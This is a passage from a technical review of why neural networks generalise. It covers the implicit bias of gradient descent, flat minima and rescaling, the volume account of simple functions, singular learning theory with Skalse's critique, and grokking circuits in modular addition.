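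Favouring wide margins can conflict with favouring small circuits, in the same way that favouring small norms can. If the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and belongs to the positive class, the widest-margin direction is (1, 2), which uses both edges. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, would use only one edge, because the loss is always steeper in w₂ and so only w₂ would change. The choice of optimiser can therefore affect how many edges a classifier uses. Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent with small steps maximises a margin based on the sum of absolute values instead of the Euclidean norm, and that an adaptive optimiser such as Adam also changes which solution is preferred.

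*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added in each layer), and L is then the number of layers. Lyu and Li define the normalised margin as the smallest training score divided by the L-th power of the weight norm. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases.

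Their theorem shows that the direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, known as KKT points. Satisfying these conditions guarantees the widest margin in a linear classifier, but not in a deep network. For ReLU networks the proof also requires infinitely small steps, and it does not cover networks with bias terms. In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the margin of a convolutional network kept increasing with or without bias terms. After 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, it was only about 0.00018. A learning rate that rose as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012.

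The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains generalisation using standard theorems that guarantee low test error for linear classifiers with wide margins. But Soudry's and Lyu and Li's results apply to any labels the model can separate, including random ones. A network trained on random labels also widens its margin after fitting them, yet does no better than chance on new images. The explanation therefore works only if true labels allow a wider margin than random labels do, by enough to account for the difference in test error.

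### Low rank, and why no norm describes it

Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a table, such as the ratings people would give films they have not seen. It is possible only if the table has some regularity. The usual assumption is low rank, which means that every row is a combination of a few basic rows. A 100 × 100 table has 10,000 entries, but if its rank is 1, 200 numbers determine all of them, one for each row and one for each column.

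In matrix factorisation, the completed table W is a product of two or more matrices, W = W₂W₁ in the simplest case, and gradient descent adjusts them until W matches the known entries. This is the same as training a network with linear layers. Gunasekar and colleagues found that small steps and a start close to zero tend to give low-rank tables, even when the network could represent any table. They conjectured that training was minimising the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. (The singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of its independent directions, and the number of non-zero ones is the rank.)

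Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, refuted the general idea with a table that has a single missing entry, x:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

With x = 0, the singular values are 1 and 1, and the nuclear norm is as small as possible. With x = 100, they are about 100 and 0.01, so the norm is large but the table is very close to rank 1. Small norm and low rank require opposite choices of x, so we can tell from the value of x that training produces which of them describes gradient descent better.

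The proof uses the determinant, which for a 2 × 2 table is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two. Under gradient flow from a suitable start, its sign never changes. If it starts positive, then as training brings the other two entries to 1, the product of x and the bottom-right entry must stay above about 1. But the bottom-right entry has to fall to 0, so x goes to infinity. When that entry is 0.01, for example, x must be over about 100. Every norm of the table goes to infinity with x, while the table gets ever closer to rank 1.

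Under common random starts, the determinant is initially positive with probability 0.5, and the theorem covers only those cases. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero applies only to a two-layer network with a particular start, although they saw the same behaviour more widely in experiments. If the known 0 is instead a small number such as 0.01, the missing entry stays finite but can still be far larger than norm minimisation would make it. The theorem therefore shows that no single norm fully describes what gradient descent does in these networks, though a norm may still describe it well on many ordinary tables. In matrix-completion experiments by Woodworth and colleagues, gradient descent from a small start nearly minimised the nuclear norm and recovered the true table.

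Low rank is closer than low norm to the idea of a small circuit, because a table of rank r needs only r hidden units. But rank and edge count still measure different things. For example, two networks with 100 inputs and 100 outputs can both have 200 edges but differ in rank. One copies each input to its own output through a separate hidden unit and has rank 100. The other adds up all the inputs in a single hidden unit, sends the total to every output, and has rank 1. A preference for low rank would favour the second network, but a preference for few edges would not distinguish between them.

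Razin's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), extends the low-rank result to some non-linear networks, including certain convolutional ones with polynomial non-linearities. Each kind of network needs its own definition of rank. Razin also found that predictors of extremely low rank can fit standard image datasets, which matters because a preference for low rank can help only if real data have low-rank solutions. He writes that the field still lacks a definition of complexity that both describes what training minimises and captures what is simple about natural data.

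### How the size of the steps matters

The results on gradient flow assume infinitely small steps. Real steps have a definite size h, and Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated what difference this makes. Let g be the gradient of the loss E and H the matrix of its second derivatives. In time h, the continuous path of steepest descent moves the weights by approximately

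−hg + (h²/2)Hg

The second term is there because the gradient changes along the way. A single step of gradient descent moves the weights by −hg and misses that term. To find a loss whose continuous path ends where the step does, one has to add something to E whose gradient is (h/2)Hg. The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, so the modified loss is

Ẽ = E + (h/4)‖∇E‖²

Gradient descent behaves approximately as if it penalised steep slopes, and larger steps make the penalty stronger. This links step size to flat minima, which are low-loss points where small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature k, the squared slope is 2kE, where E is the loss above the minimum, so at the same E the penalty is larger in a sharply curved valley than in a gently curved one.

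The earlier example network, f(x) = pqx, shows the effect exactly. Under gradient flow, p² − q² never changes, so weights that start very unequal stay that way. A gradient descent step of size h multiplies this difference by 1 − h²r²x², where r is the network's error. If the steps are small enough for training to stay stable, the weights become slightly more equal. For a given product pq, more equal weights have a smaller norm and also a smaller curvature, which at a perfect fit is x²(p² + q²). In Barrett and Dherin's simulations of this network, larger learning rates did lead to solutions with smaller norms.

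They report the same pattern in small networks trained on handwritten digits and in ResNets (residual networks) trained on CIFAR10. Larger learning rates led to flatter minima and better test accuracy. They also added the squared gradient to the loss as an explicit penalty, and this too improved the test accuracy of a ResNet. This experiment is better evidence that the penalty itself helps, because changing the learning rate affects many other things.

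The approximation holds only for moderate step sizes. Barrett and Dherin could not calculate the upper limit, though their experiments suggest that common learning rates are often small enough. The modified loss has the same local minima as the original, so the penalty does not help training escape a bad one. Once the network fits every example exactly, the gradient is zero and the penalty disappears, so it can affect which solution training reaches but cannot keep simplifying the network afterwards.

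Larger steps have a cruder effect, preventing gradient descent from settling at sharply curved minima. Near a minimum with curvature k, each step of size h multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − hk, so the distance grows if k is greater than 2/h. If h = 0.1, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below 20. With x = 1, the network pqx can settle at p = q = 1, where the curvature is 2, but not at p = 10 and q = 0.1, where it is about 100.

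### Gradient noise and flat minima

Because stochastic gradient descent uses small batches of examples, each step contains some random error. A popular explanation for its success is that this noise moves the weights out of narrow valleys of the loss but not wide ones, and that solutions in wide valleys generalise better.

One reason to expect flat minima to generalise is that they have short descriptions, which are linked to low test error. If small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, the weights need not be written down precisely. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights between −1 and 1. Storing them to the nearest 0.1 takes about 4,300 bits, whereas storing them to the nearest 0.001 takes about 11,000. In the modular addition task, a description must be shorter than about 5,500 bits to give a useful error bound, so only the less precise version would give one.

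Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived what batches add to Barrett and Dherin's formula. On average over the possible orders of the batches, training with step size h follows the loss

E + (h/4)‖∇E‖² + (h/4m) Σ ‖∇Eᵢ − ∇E‖²

where m is the number of batches in an epoch and Eᵢ is the loss on batch i. The last term is large where different batches pull the weights in different directions. Stochastic gradient descent therefore avoids regions where the batches disagree, as well as steep ones. When batches are small, the strength of the whole penalty is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, which fits the common observation that small batches and large steps generalise better.

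This penalty could add to the advantage that shared circuits have over stored answers, because batches that use the same circuit may produce similar gradients. Smith and colleagues did not examine circuits, so this is a conjecture. The penalty also disappears when the network fits every example exactly, because every batch then has zero gradient. With cross-entropy loss the fit is never exact, so some penalty remains, but it weakens as training goes on.

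The derivation assumes that h × m is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. For 50,000 images, batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, h × m is about 39. Their experiments support the formula more than this would suggest. When they trained with a small learning rate and added the penalty explicitly, test accuracy rose to the level reached with larger learning rates.

### Rescaling changes sharpness but not the function

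In 2017, Dinh and colleagues raised an objection to any explanation that relies on flatness. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a hidden unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves every answer the same, but it can make the minimum much sharper. The network pqx has the same symmetry. These settings all compute f(x) = x, and the curvature is for a single training example with x = 1:

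| p | q | Curvature | p² × curvature along p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 10,000 | 1 |

All three have the same test error, so flatness in this sense cannot be what makes a function generalise. The same argument applies to weight norm, which rescaling also changes.

One reply is to measure flatness relative to the size of each weight, which removes the differences, as the last column shows. This also fits the argument from rounding, since a weight of 100 can be rounded more coarsely than a weight of 0.01 if percentage error is what matters. For one training example, squared error and a perfect fit, the number in the last column is the square of the term for p in Jacot's complexity measure R. A network that is flat in this relative sense therefore has a small R and needs few connections. So flat minima and small circuits may be partly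 the same explanation, at least for networks in which training increases relative flatness.

Another reply is that training rarely reaches the extreme settings. Gradient flow preserves p² − q², and finite steps reduce it, so a network that starts with balanced weights never gets to p = 100 and q = 0.01. Razin and Cohen note that in linear networks, standard random initialisations close to zero are approximately balanced. Sharpness could therefore still be informative for comparing networks trained in similar ways. But flatness would then be a symptom of some property of the function, and the explanation would have to identify that property.

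Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, propose a candidate measure called geometric complexity. It is the squared sensitivity of the network's outputs, before the final activation, to small changes in the input, averaged over the training inputs. It depends only on the function the network computes, so rescaling the weights without changing that function does not affect it. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR10, they found that geometric complexity fell as they strengthened penalties on weight norm, steep gradients or the size of the layers' weight matrices. Large learning rates and small batches also lowered it. This suggests that several preferences that look different when described in terms of weights have a similar effect on the function.

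That effect can favour a solution with more edges. For a network without hidden layers, geometric complexity equals the sum of the squared weights. In the two-weight example it is 5 for (1, 2) and 6.25 for (0, 2.5), so the solution with two edges is simpler by this measure. Dherin and colleagues also trained a large network to fit ten points on a parabola. Its function started almost flat and gradually became more complex, without unnecessary bends. As in the difference-of-squares example, the final function was simple because training added little complexity, and there was no earlier, more complicated function to simplify.

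### Training without noise

Gradient noise is not necessary for good generalisation on CIFAR10. Geiping and colleagues showed this in 2021 by training modern image networks with full batches, which removes the noise by computing each step from the whole training set. With suitable settings and explicit regularisation, the networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

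Defenders of implicit regularisation can reply that the explicit regularisation replaced the effect of the noise. It included a penalty on gradient norms, the same kind of term that Smith and colleagues derived from small batches. On this reading, the experiment shows that training doesn't need the randomness, though its average effect may still matter. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the claim considerably, because noise becomes one of several ways to apply a penalty, and shaking weights out of narrow valleys no longer has a special role.

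It also makes the experiment hard to use as evidence for or against the simplification hypothesis. If a gradient penalty can produce a simple circuit, noise isn't needed to explain one. But test accuracy cannot show whether the penalty made these networks' circuits simpler.

### Recent extensions

Much of the theory still concerns simplified networks. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) aims to extend results on the type of network that Woodworth and colleagues studied from infinitely small steps to ordinary and stochastic gradient descent, with more than two layers. A 2022 result shows that in ReLU networks trained with squared loss, gradient flow reaches exactly the least-norm solution if the training inputs are all at right angles to one another. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) studies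 how far from that solution gradient descent ends up under the looser condition that the data have very many dimensions.

Theorems about plain gradient descent do not automatically apply to large language models, which are usually trained with Adam or a related method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) repeats Barrett and Dherin's type of calculation for Adam and for RMSProp, a similar method. The choice of optimiser could affect the size of circuits even where test accuracy is similar, since changing from gradient descent to coordinate descent is enough to turn a two-edge classifier into a one-edge classifier.

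All these explanations also assume that training finds a good solution because of the path the optimiser takes. Experiments with networks found without gradient descent cast doubt on this.

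## Whether simple functions win because they fill more of parameter space

According to the volume account, the optimiser's path matters little because weights that compute simple functions take up far more of parameter space than weights that compute complicated ones. Almost any method of finding weights that fit the data will therefore probably end at a simple function.

### Counting weight settings

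A single artificial neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, is small enough to check by hand. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them compute "always 0", four compute "always 1", and the other 11 each compute a different function. A setting drawn at random therefore gives a constant function 59% of the time, whereas a function drawn at random from the 16 possible ones would be constant only 12.5% of the time.

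Training data rule out some settings and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose the training examples are the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), both with the correct answer 0. Fifteen settings fit both examples, and 12 of those compute the simplest function, "always 0". Picking one of the 15 at random would give that function 80% of the time.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the same effect in neural networks. The parameter-function map is the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights. If P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f, and K(f) is the complexity of f, the proposed bound is

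P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. The reasoning is close to the description-length argument. One way to describe a function is to describe the network and then say where in parameter space the function lies. If each further bit cuts the space in half, a function that fills 1/1,024 of the space takes about 10 bits to locate. A function that fills a large share must therefore have a short description, provided that the network itself is easy to describe.

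The bound prevents complicated functions from filling much of parameter space, but simple functions may fill very little of it too. Valle-Pérez and colleagues note that the underlying theory shows what form a bias would take but does not prove that a map is biased. The size of any bias has to be measured. The true K(f) is also impossible to compute, so they estimate it with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to file compression methods and gives low values to strings with repeating patterns.

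### Boolean functions and the chaotic regime

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough measurements, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Their networks take seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 0 or 1. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a function can be written as a string of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew 100 million random parameter settings for a network with 10 layers of 40 units and recorded which function each setting produced. With weights of ordinary size, the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

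A bias towards simple functions has to be strong to be useful, because complicated functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to the measured result. If the probability were proportional to 2^(−0.8K) instead, the functions at complexity 100 would together be about a million times as likely as those near 0.

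To find out whether the bias matters for generalisation, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by increasing σ, the spread of the distribution from which they drew the weights. Their networks used the tanh activation, an S-shaped curve. When σ is large enough, such networks enter a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many more complicated functions that random networks mostly computed those.

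They then trained networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the chaotic networks (σ = 8) did significantly worse and usually learned a function more complicated than the correct one. The networks with σ = 1 tended to err towards functions that were too simple. Both did badly when the correct function was very complicated. A learner that picked uniformly from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

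Changing σ also changes where training starts, so the worse results might have come from poorer optimisation. Mingard and colleagues partly address this by predicting the complexity of the learned functions without training anything. They multiplied the measured probability of each level of complexity by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε gets m random examples right. For example, a function with a 10% error rate has about one chance in 850 of getting 64 examples right. The prediction reproduced the main trends in the trained networks at both values of σ and for several correct functions and training set sizes. If poor optimisation had been the main cause, this prediction should have failed, because it leaves out the optimiser.

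The evidence is weaker for images. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR10 images also made more test errors as σ increased, and random networks with a larger σ had more complicated decision boundaries. But the same prediction was not feasible for systems this large, so optimisation remains a possible cause of the extra errors.

### Random networks that happen to fit

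A more direct test is to remove gradient descent. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) did this with a method called guess and check, which redraws every weight at random until the network classifies all the training images correctly. The network was LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, and it was given between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10. This network can fit the training images and still generalise badly, since Chiang and colleagues found weights that classified every training image correctly and 10,000 test images wrongly. Guess and check did not find such weights. Its networks did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

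"About as well" depends on how they made the comparison. Scaling up the weights of a network that already classifies correctly lowers its loss without changing any answer, so they rescaled the weights before measuring the loss and then compared only networks with similar losses. They acknowledged that stochastic gradient descent does much better without this matching, since most random networks have higher losses. The matching is questionable because gradient descent itself helps to reach a low rescaled loss, which roughly means a wide margin, so comparing only networks with similar losses removes part of the effect under study.

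Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, an unusually wide range. This made the outputs so large that the loss almost vanished as soon as the answers were right, and training effectively stopped. Random sampling avoids this problem because the scale of a layer's weights does not affect this ReLU network's answers. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 LeNets for each method, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and a test set of 2,008 images.

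| Method | Weights drawn from | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | −1 to 1 | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | A suitably smaller range | 96.3% |

Networks sampled at random from those that fit the training data have an error rate of 17.2%, compared with 3.7% for networks trained by gradient descent and about 50% for blind guessing. Random sampling therefore gives about 33 of the 46 percentage points that trained networks gain over guessing, and gradient descent adds the remaining 13 or so.

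In another experiment, Peleg and Hein took 500 networks found by guess and check, all of which already fitted the 16 images, and trained them further with gradient descent. Mean test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. This implies that the networks that generalise best are a small fraction of those that fit the images, and that gradient descent reaches them even when it starts from a typical network that fits.

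Mingard and colleagues might not object. They claim to explain only why large networks generalise at all, not why one network generalises better than another. They also expect stochastic gradient descent to add useful inductive biases, including through the features it learns, and suspect that much of the recent progress in large models comes from such biases. Still, an improvement that removes nearly four-fifths of the errors is substantial.

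These experiments are small because the number of random guesses needed to fit a training set grows exponentially with its size. A function that answers at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of fitting 16 two-class images, and about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of fitting 32. For the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, which have ten classes, the chance is 1 in 10^50,000. Random networks fit real images more often than this, but still far too rarely to run the experiment on the full dataset. Nobody knows whether random networks that fit all 50,000 images would generalise nearly as well as trained ones.

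Other searches without gradients can handle more data. Chiang and colleagues tried one that changes a single weight at a time and another that tests random points near the best solution so far. Both generalised about as well as gradient descent. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, the image network VGG13 did far better than a linear model under each of 13 training methods, two of which used no gradients. But these gradient-free methods move through parameter space step by step and could have their own biases. Chiang and colleagues recognise that the methods' success is not direct evidence about volume.

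### Width, depth and architecture

If the volume account explains why larger networks generalise better, random sampling should improve as networks grow. Chiang and colleagues reported that it improved with width, again among networks with matched losses. Peleg and Hein took plain averages and found no such improvement. When they widened LeNet from 269 weights to 43,746, the test accuracy of random sampling on MNIST hardly changed, while that of gradient descent clearly improved. The probability that a random network fits the data also hardly changed. Greater depth made random sampling worse and either hurt gradient descent or made no difference, though Peleg and Hein warn that this may be true only of very small training sets.

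In matrix factorisation, a network of linear layers has to recover a low-rank table from partial information. For this task, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check gets worse as the layers get wider. In the limit, it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Because earlier theorems guarantee that gradient descent generalises well in some of these cases, the researchers say this is, to their knowledge, the first proof that the optimiser can be necessary. They also prove that guess and check improves with depth until it is perfect, if the layers are linear and the weights come from a normalised Gaussian distribution.

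Completing a table with missing entries gives some intuition for both results. In a wide two-layer network, each entry is a sum of random products, one for each hidden unit. With enough units, the entries become almost independent, so a random table that matches the known entries contains no information about the missing ones. In a very deep network, the table is a product of many random matrices. Such a product stretches one direction far more than the others, so it is close to rank 1.

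Depth therefore has the opposite effect to the one Peleg and Hein saw on images, and neither result is likely to hold for networks in general. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) examined untrained networks and concluded that a preference for simple functions depends on components such as ReLU units, residual connections and layer normalisation, and is not inherent in neural networks. Other architectures can favour any chosen level of complexity. So the volume account must be about particular architectures, which happen to be the ones in common use.

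### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, makes the idea of volume more precise. It treats learning as Bayesian. Every setting of the weights starts with a prior probability, and the training data multiply it by e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss on them. The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the total that results in that region, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. For large n, it is approximately

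F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is now the loss at the best point in the region, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the learning coefficient (also known as the RLCT).

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of weights with a loss within ε of the best shrinks as ε gets smaller. For small ε, this volume is approximately c × ε^λ, where c is a constant. If a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight can take any value, so these weights form a strip of width 2√ε and λ is ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller makes the disc's area a hundred times smaller, but the strip's only ten times smaller. In a model with d weights, λ is d/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction around the solution. Weights that are redundant, or that affect the loss only weakly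 near the solution, make λ smaller.

The factor e^(−nL) is negligible for weights whose loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n, so only a volume of about c × n^(−λ) counts. Multiplying that volume by e^(−nL) and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy, nL + λ log n, plus a constant from c.

The overall size of a basin enters through that constant. A basin a thousand times larger with the same λ has a free energy lower by 6.9, and this difference does not grow with n. The theory therefore does not simply restate the preference for flat minima. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction by Jesse Hoogland, makes this one of its main points. The rescaling that changes sharpness also leaves the learning coefficient unchanged. In the network pqx, one direction is free everywhere along the curve pq = 1, so λ is ½ at both p = 1 and p = 100.

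The better solution can change as the amount of data grows, because nL grows faster than λ log n. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 50.

| Examples (n) | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complicated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 231 |
| 1,000 | 119 | 355 |
| 10,000 | 592 | 561 |
| 100,000 | 5,115 | 1,576 |

With n = 1,000 examples, the complicated solution's better fit lowers its free energy by 40, but its higher λ raises it by 276. The simple solution is more probable until n reaches about 9,100, and then the change is abrupt. At n = 9,000 the simple solution is 67 times as probable as the complicated one, and at n = 9,500 the complicated one is about 800,000 times as probable as the simple one. These figures ignore the constants. Such sudden changes are a large part of why the theory attracts researchers.

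Here n is the number of training examples, not training steps. As n grows, the preferred solution becomes more complicated, whereas the simplification hypothesis is about a network that becomes simpler while training on a fixed dataset. In grokking, the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data, so the theory should favour the one with the lower λ throughout, which does not by itself explain why the network memorises first. That presumably depends on the path gradient descent takes, which a Bayesian theory leaves out.

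### Skalse's criticism and the replies

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain why neural networks generalise. The functions a learner tends to find depend on its prior and its parameter-function map. The theorems hold for a very wide range of priors and maps, including those of learners that generalise badly, so they cannot explain what is special about neural networks. In particular, the theory does not require solutions with a low λ to be simple functions.

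His example is a model with 15 parameters for polynomials up to the fourth power of x, built so that a complicated polynomial has more redundant parameters than a simple one. A smaller model makes the same point:

f(x) = s³ + tx⁴

Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with the correct answer 1. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit, and the constant seems the more sensible guess. To compute the constant to within 0.001 in each coefficient, s must lie in an interval around 1 that is about 0.00067 wide. To compute x⁴ to the same precision, s³ must be within 0.001 of 0, so s can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The tolerance for t is the same in both cases, so x⁴ fills 300 times as much parameter space. It also has a lower λ, ⅔ instead of 1. The learner therefore favours x⁴, the worse answer, even though it satisfies the theory's assumptions.

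Skalse adds that the theorems concern the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already explains generalisation. He favours the volume account, in which exponentially more weight settings of real networks produce simple functions than complex ones, and gradient descent behaves approximately like random sampling from the settings that fit the training data. Peleg and Hein's results make the claim about gradient descent harder to defend.

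In the discussion under Skalse's post, Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, distinguished two questions. The first is how a model with surplus parameters can generalise at all. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, because λ can be far below d/2. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. He agreed that the theory is far from answering this, and that some introductions had given readers a different impression. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

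Murfet still sees progress on the second question. Under the theory's assumptions, the expected loss on new data is approximately L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution and ν is a second coefficient called the singular fluctuation. This reduces the question to why L₀, λ and ν are low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepts that this reduction is not trivial but thinks studying the parameter-function map is a quicker way to answer the question.

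Other defenders called the polynomial example pathological. Its redundancies are much the same everywhere in parameter space, whereas a neural network's redundancies depend on what it computes. Suppose the data come from a network with three hidden neurons, and the learner has four, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight. If the fourth neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight can take any value without changing the output. Only seven of the eight weights then matter, so λ is at most 3.5 instead of 4. Data from a smaller network therefore give the learner a solution with a lower λ. Skalse agrees that low λ and simplicity probably go together in neural networks, but says that this is an additional assumption that doesn't follow from the theory.

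One commenter used a similar argument against Skalse. The bound on P(f) applies to any map that is easy to describe, including one that fits polynomials, and it allows simple functions to have low probability. It does not explain why neural networks give high probability to so many useful simple functions when other models do not. The Boolean experiments show that some networks have this bias, but neither Skalse's account nor Watanabe's explains why.

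### A simple function with a complicated circuit

P(f) counts every weight setting that computes f, whatever circuit it uses. The volume account therefore leaves open whether a network computes a simple function in a simple way.

Random sampling can favour the larger circuit. Suppose a network has two parallel paths from input to output with strengths a and b, so that f(x) = (a + b)x, and the data require f(x) = x. If a and b are uniformly random between −1 and 1, the solutions lie on the line a + b = 1 with a anywhere from 0 to 1. One of the paths has a strength below 0.01 in only 2% of these solutions. In the rest, both paths contribute, although one would be enough to compute this simple function. The learning coefficient does not distinguish these cases, because it is ½ at every point on the line. In larger networks it can differ between two circuits that compute the same function, so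 it is potentially more informative about circuits than P(f).

In the guess-and-check experiments, each network's weights came from a single random draw, so simplification during training cannot explain why these networks classified 83% of new digits correctly from 16 examples. It could still explain the rise to 95% when gradient descent continued from those networks. Peleg and Hein found that the further training produced wider margins, but they did not examine the circuits.

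## How circuits change when small networks begin to generalise

Test accuracy cannot show whether training makes a circuit simpler, so several groups have examined the insides of small networks at different stages of training. In networks trained on modular addition and a parity task, the computation became simpler as test accuracy jumped. In a network that finds shortest paths, most of the measured simplification came after the network had already generalised.

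### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues studied their transformer's weights to work out how it adds modulo 113. The network places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, but neighbouring numbers need not sit next to each other. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k/113 of a full turn. At k = 14, for example, 60 sits at about 156° and 70 at about 242°. The two angles add up to 398°, which is the same position as 38°, where 17 sits. This is the right answer, since 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113.

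The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it needs trigonometric identities to add the angles. With w = 2πk/113, these are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The middle of the network computes these products and sums. The last step gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, made up of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

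One circle is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network in the main experiment uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the networks in the other four runs use three or four.

These five key frequencies are important features in the sense used here, because deleting any one of them from the output raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything except these five lowered the test loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

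### The circuit forms before test accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues used two measures based on the key frequencies to follow the circuit through training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the training loss when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread across all frequencies, so removing the five key ones does little damage to them. Excluded loss is therefore low while the network still relies on memorisation and high when it relies on the circuit.

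| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The rotation circuit grows for about 8,000 epochs while test accuracy hardly changes. To see how this can happen, suppose that on an unseen pair the circuit adds 5 to the score of the right answer, while the memorised solution adds 8 to the score of a wrong one. If the memorised solution's contribution shrinks gradually, the network's answer stays wrong until that contribution drops below 5, then suddenly becomes right. On training pairs, both solutions raise the score of the right answer, so training accuracy stays at 100% throughout.

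The network's weights shrink smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised solution. This removal seems to cause the jump in test accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the other frequencies by hand at earlier points in training, the network did better on test data, so those frequencies were interfering with an ability to generalise that it already had.

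As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, researchers typically derive these measures from the final circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures would therefore miss an early circuit that generalised in some other way and later disappeared. They also cannot predict when the jump will come.

### Two circuits with different costs

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that weight decay removes the memorised solution and keeps the rotation circuit because the rotation circuit is more efficient. It produces equally large logits with a smaller weight norm.

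When a circuit fits the training data, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so it pushes the weights up, while weight decay pushes them down. If one circuit needs a norm of 5 to produce a certain logit and another needs a norm of 10, the penalty is four times as large for the second, because it is proportional to the square of the norm. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the first circuit and weakening the second, even though both already classify every training example correctly.

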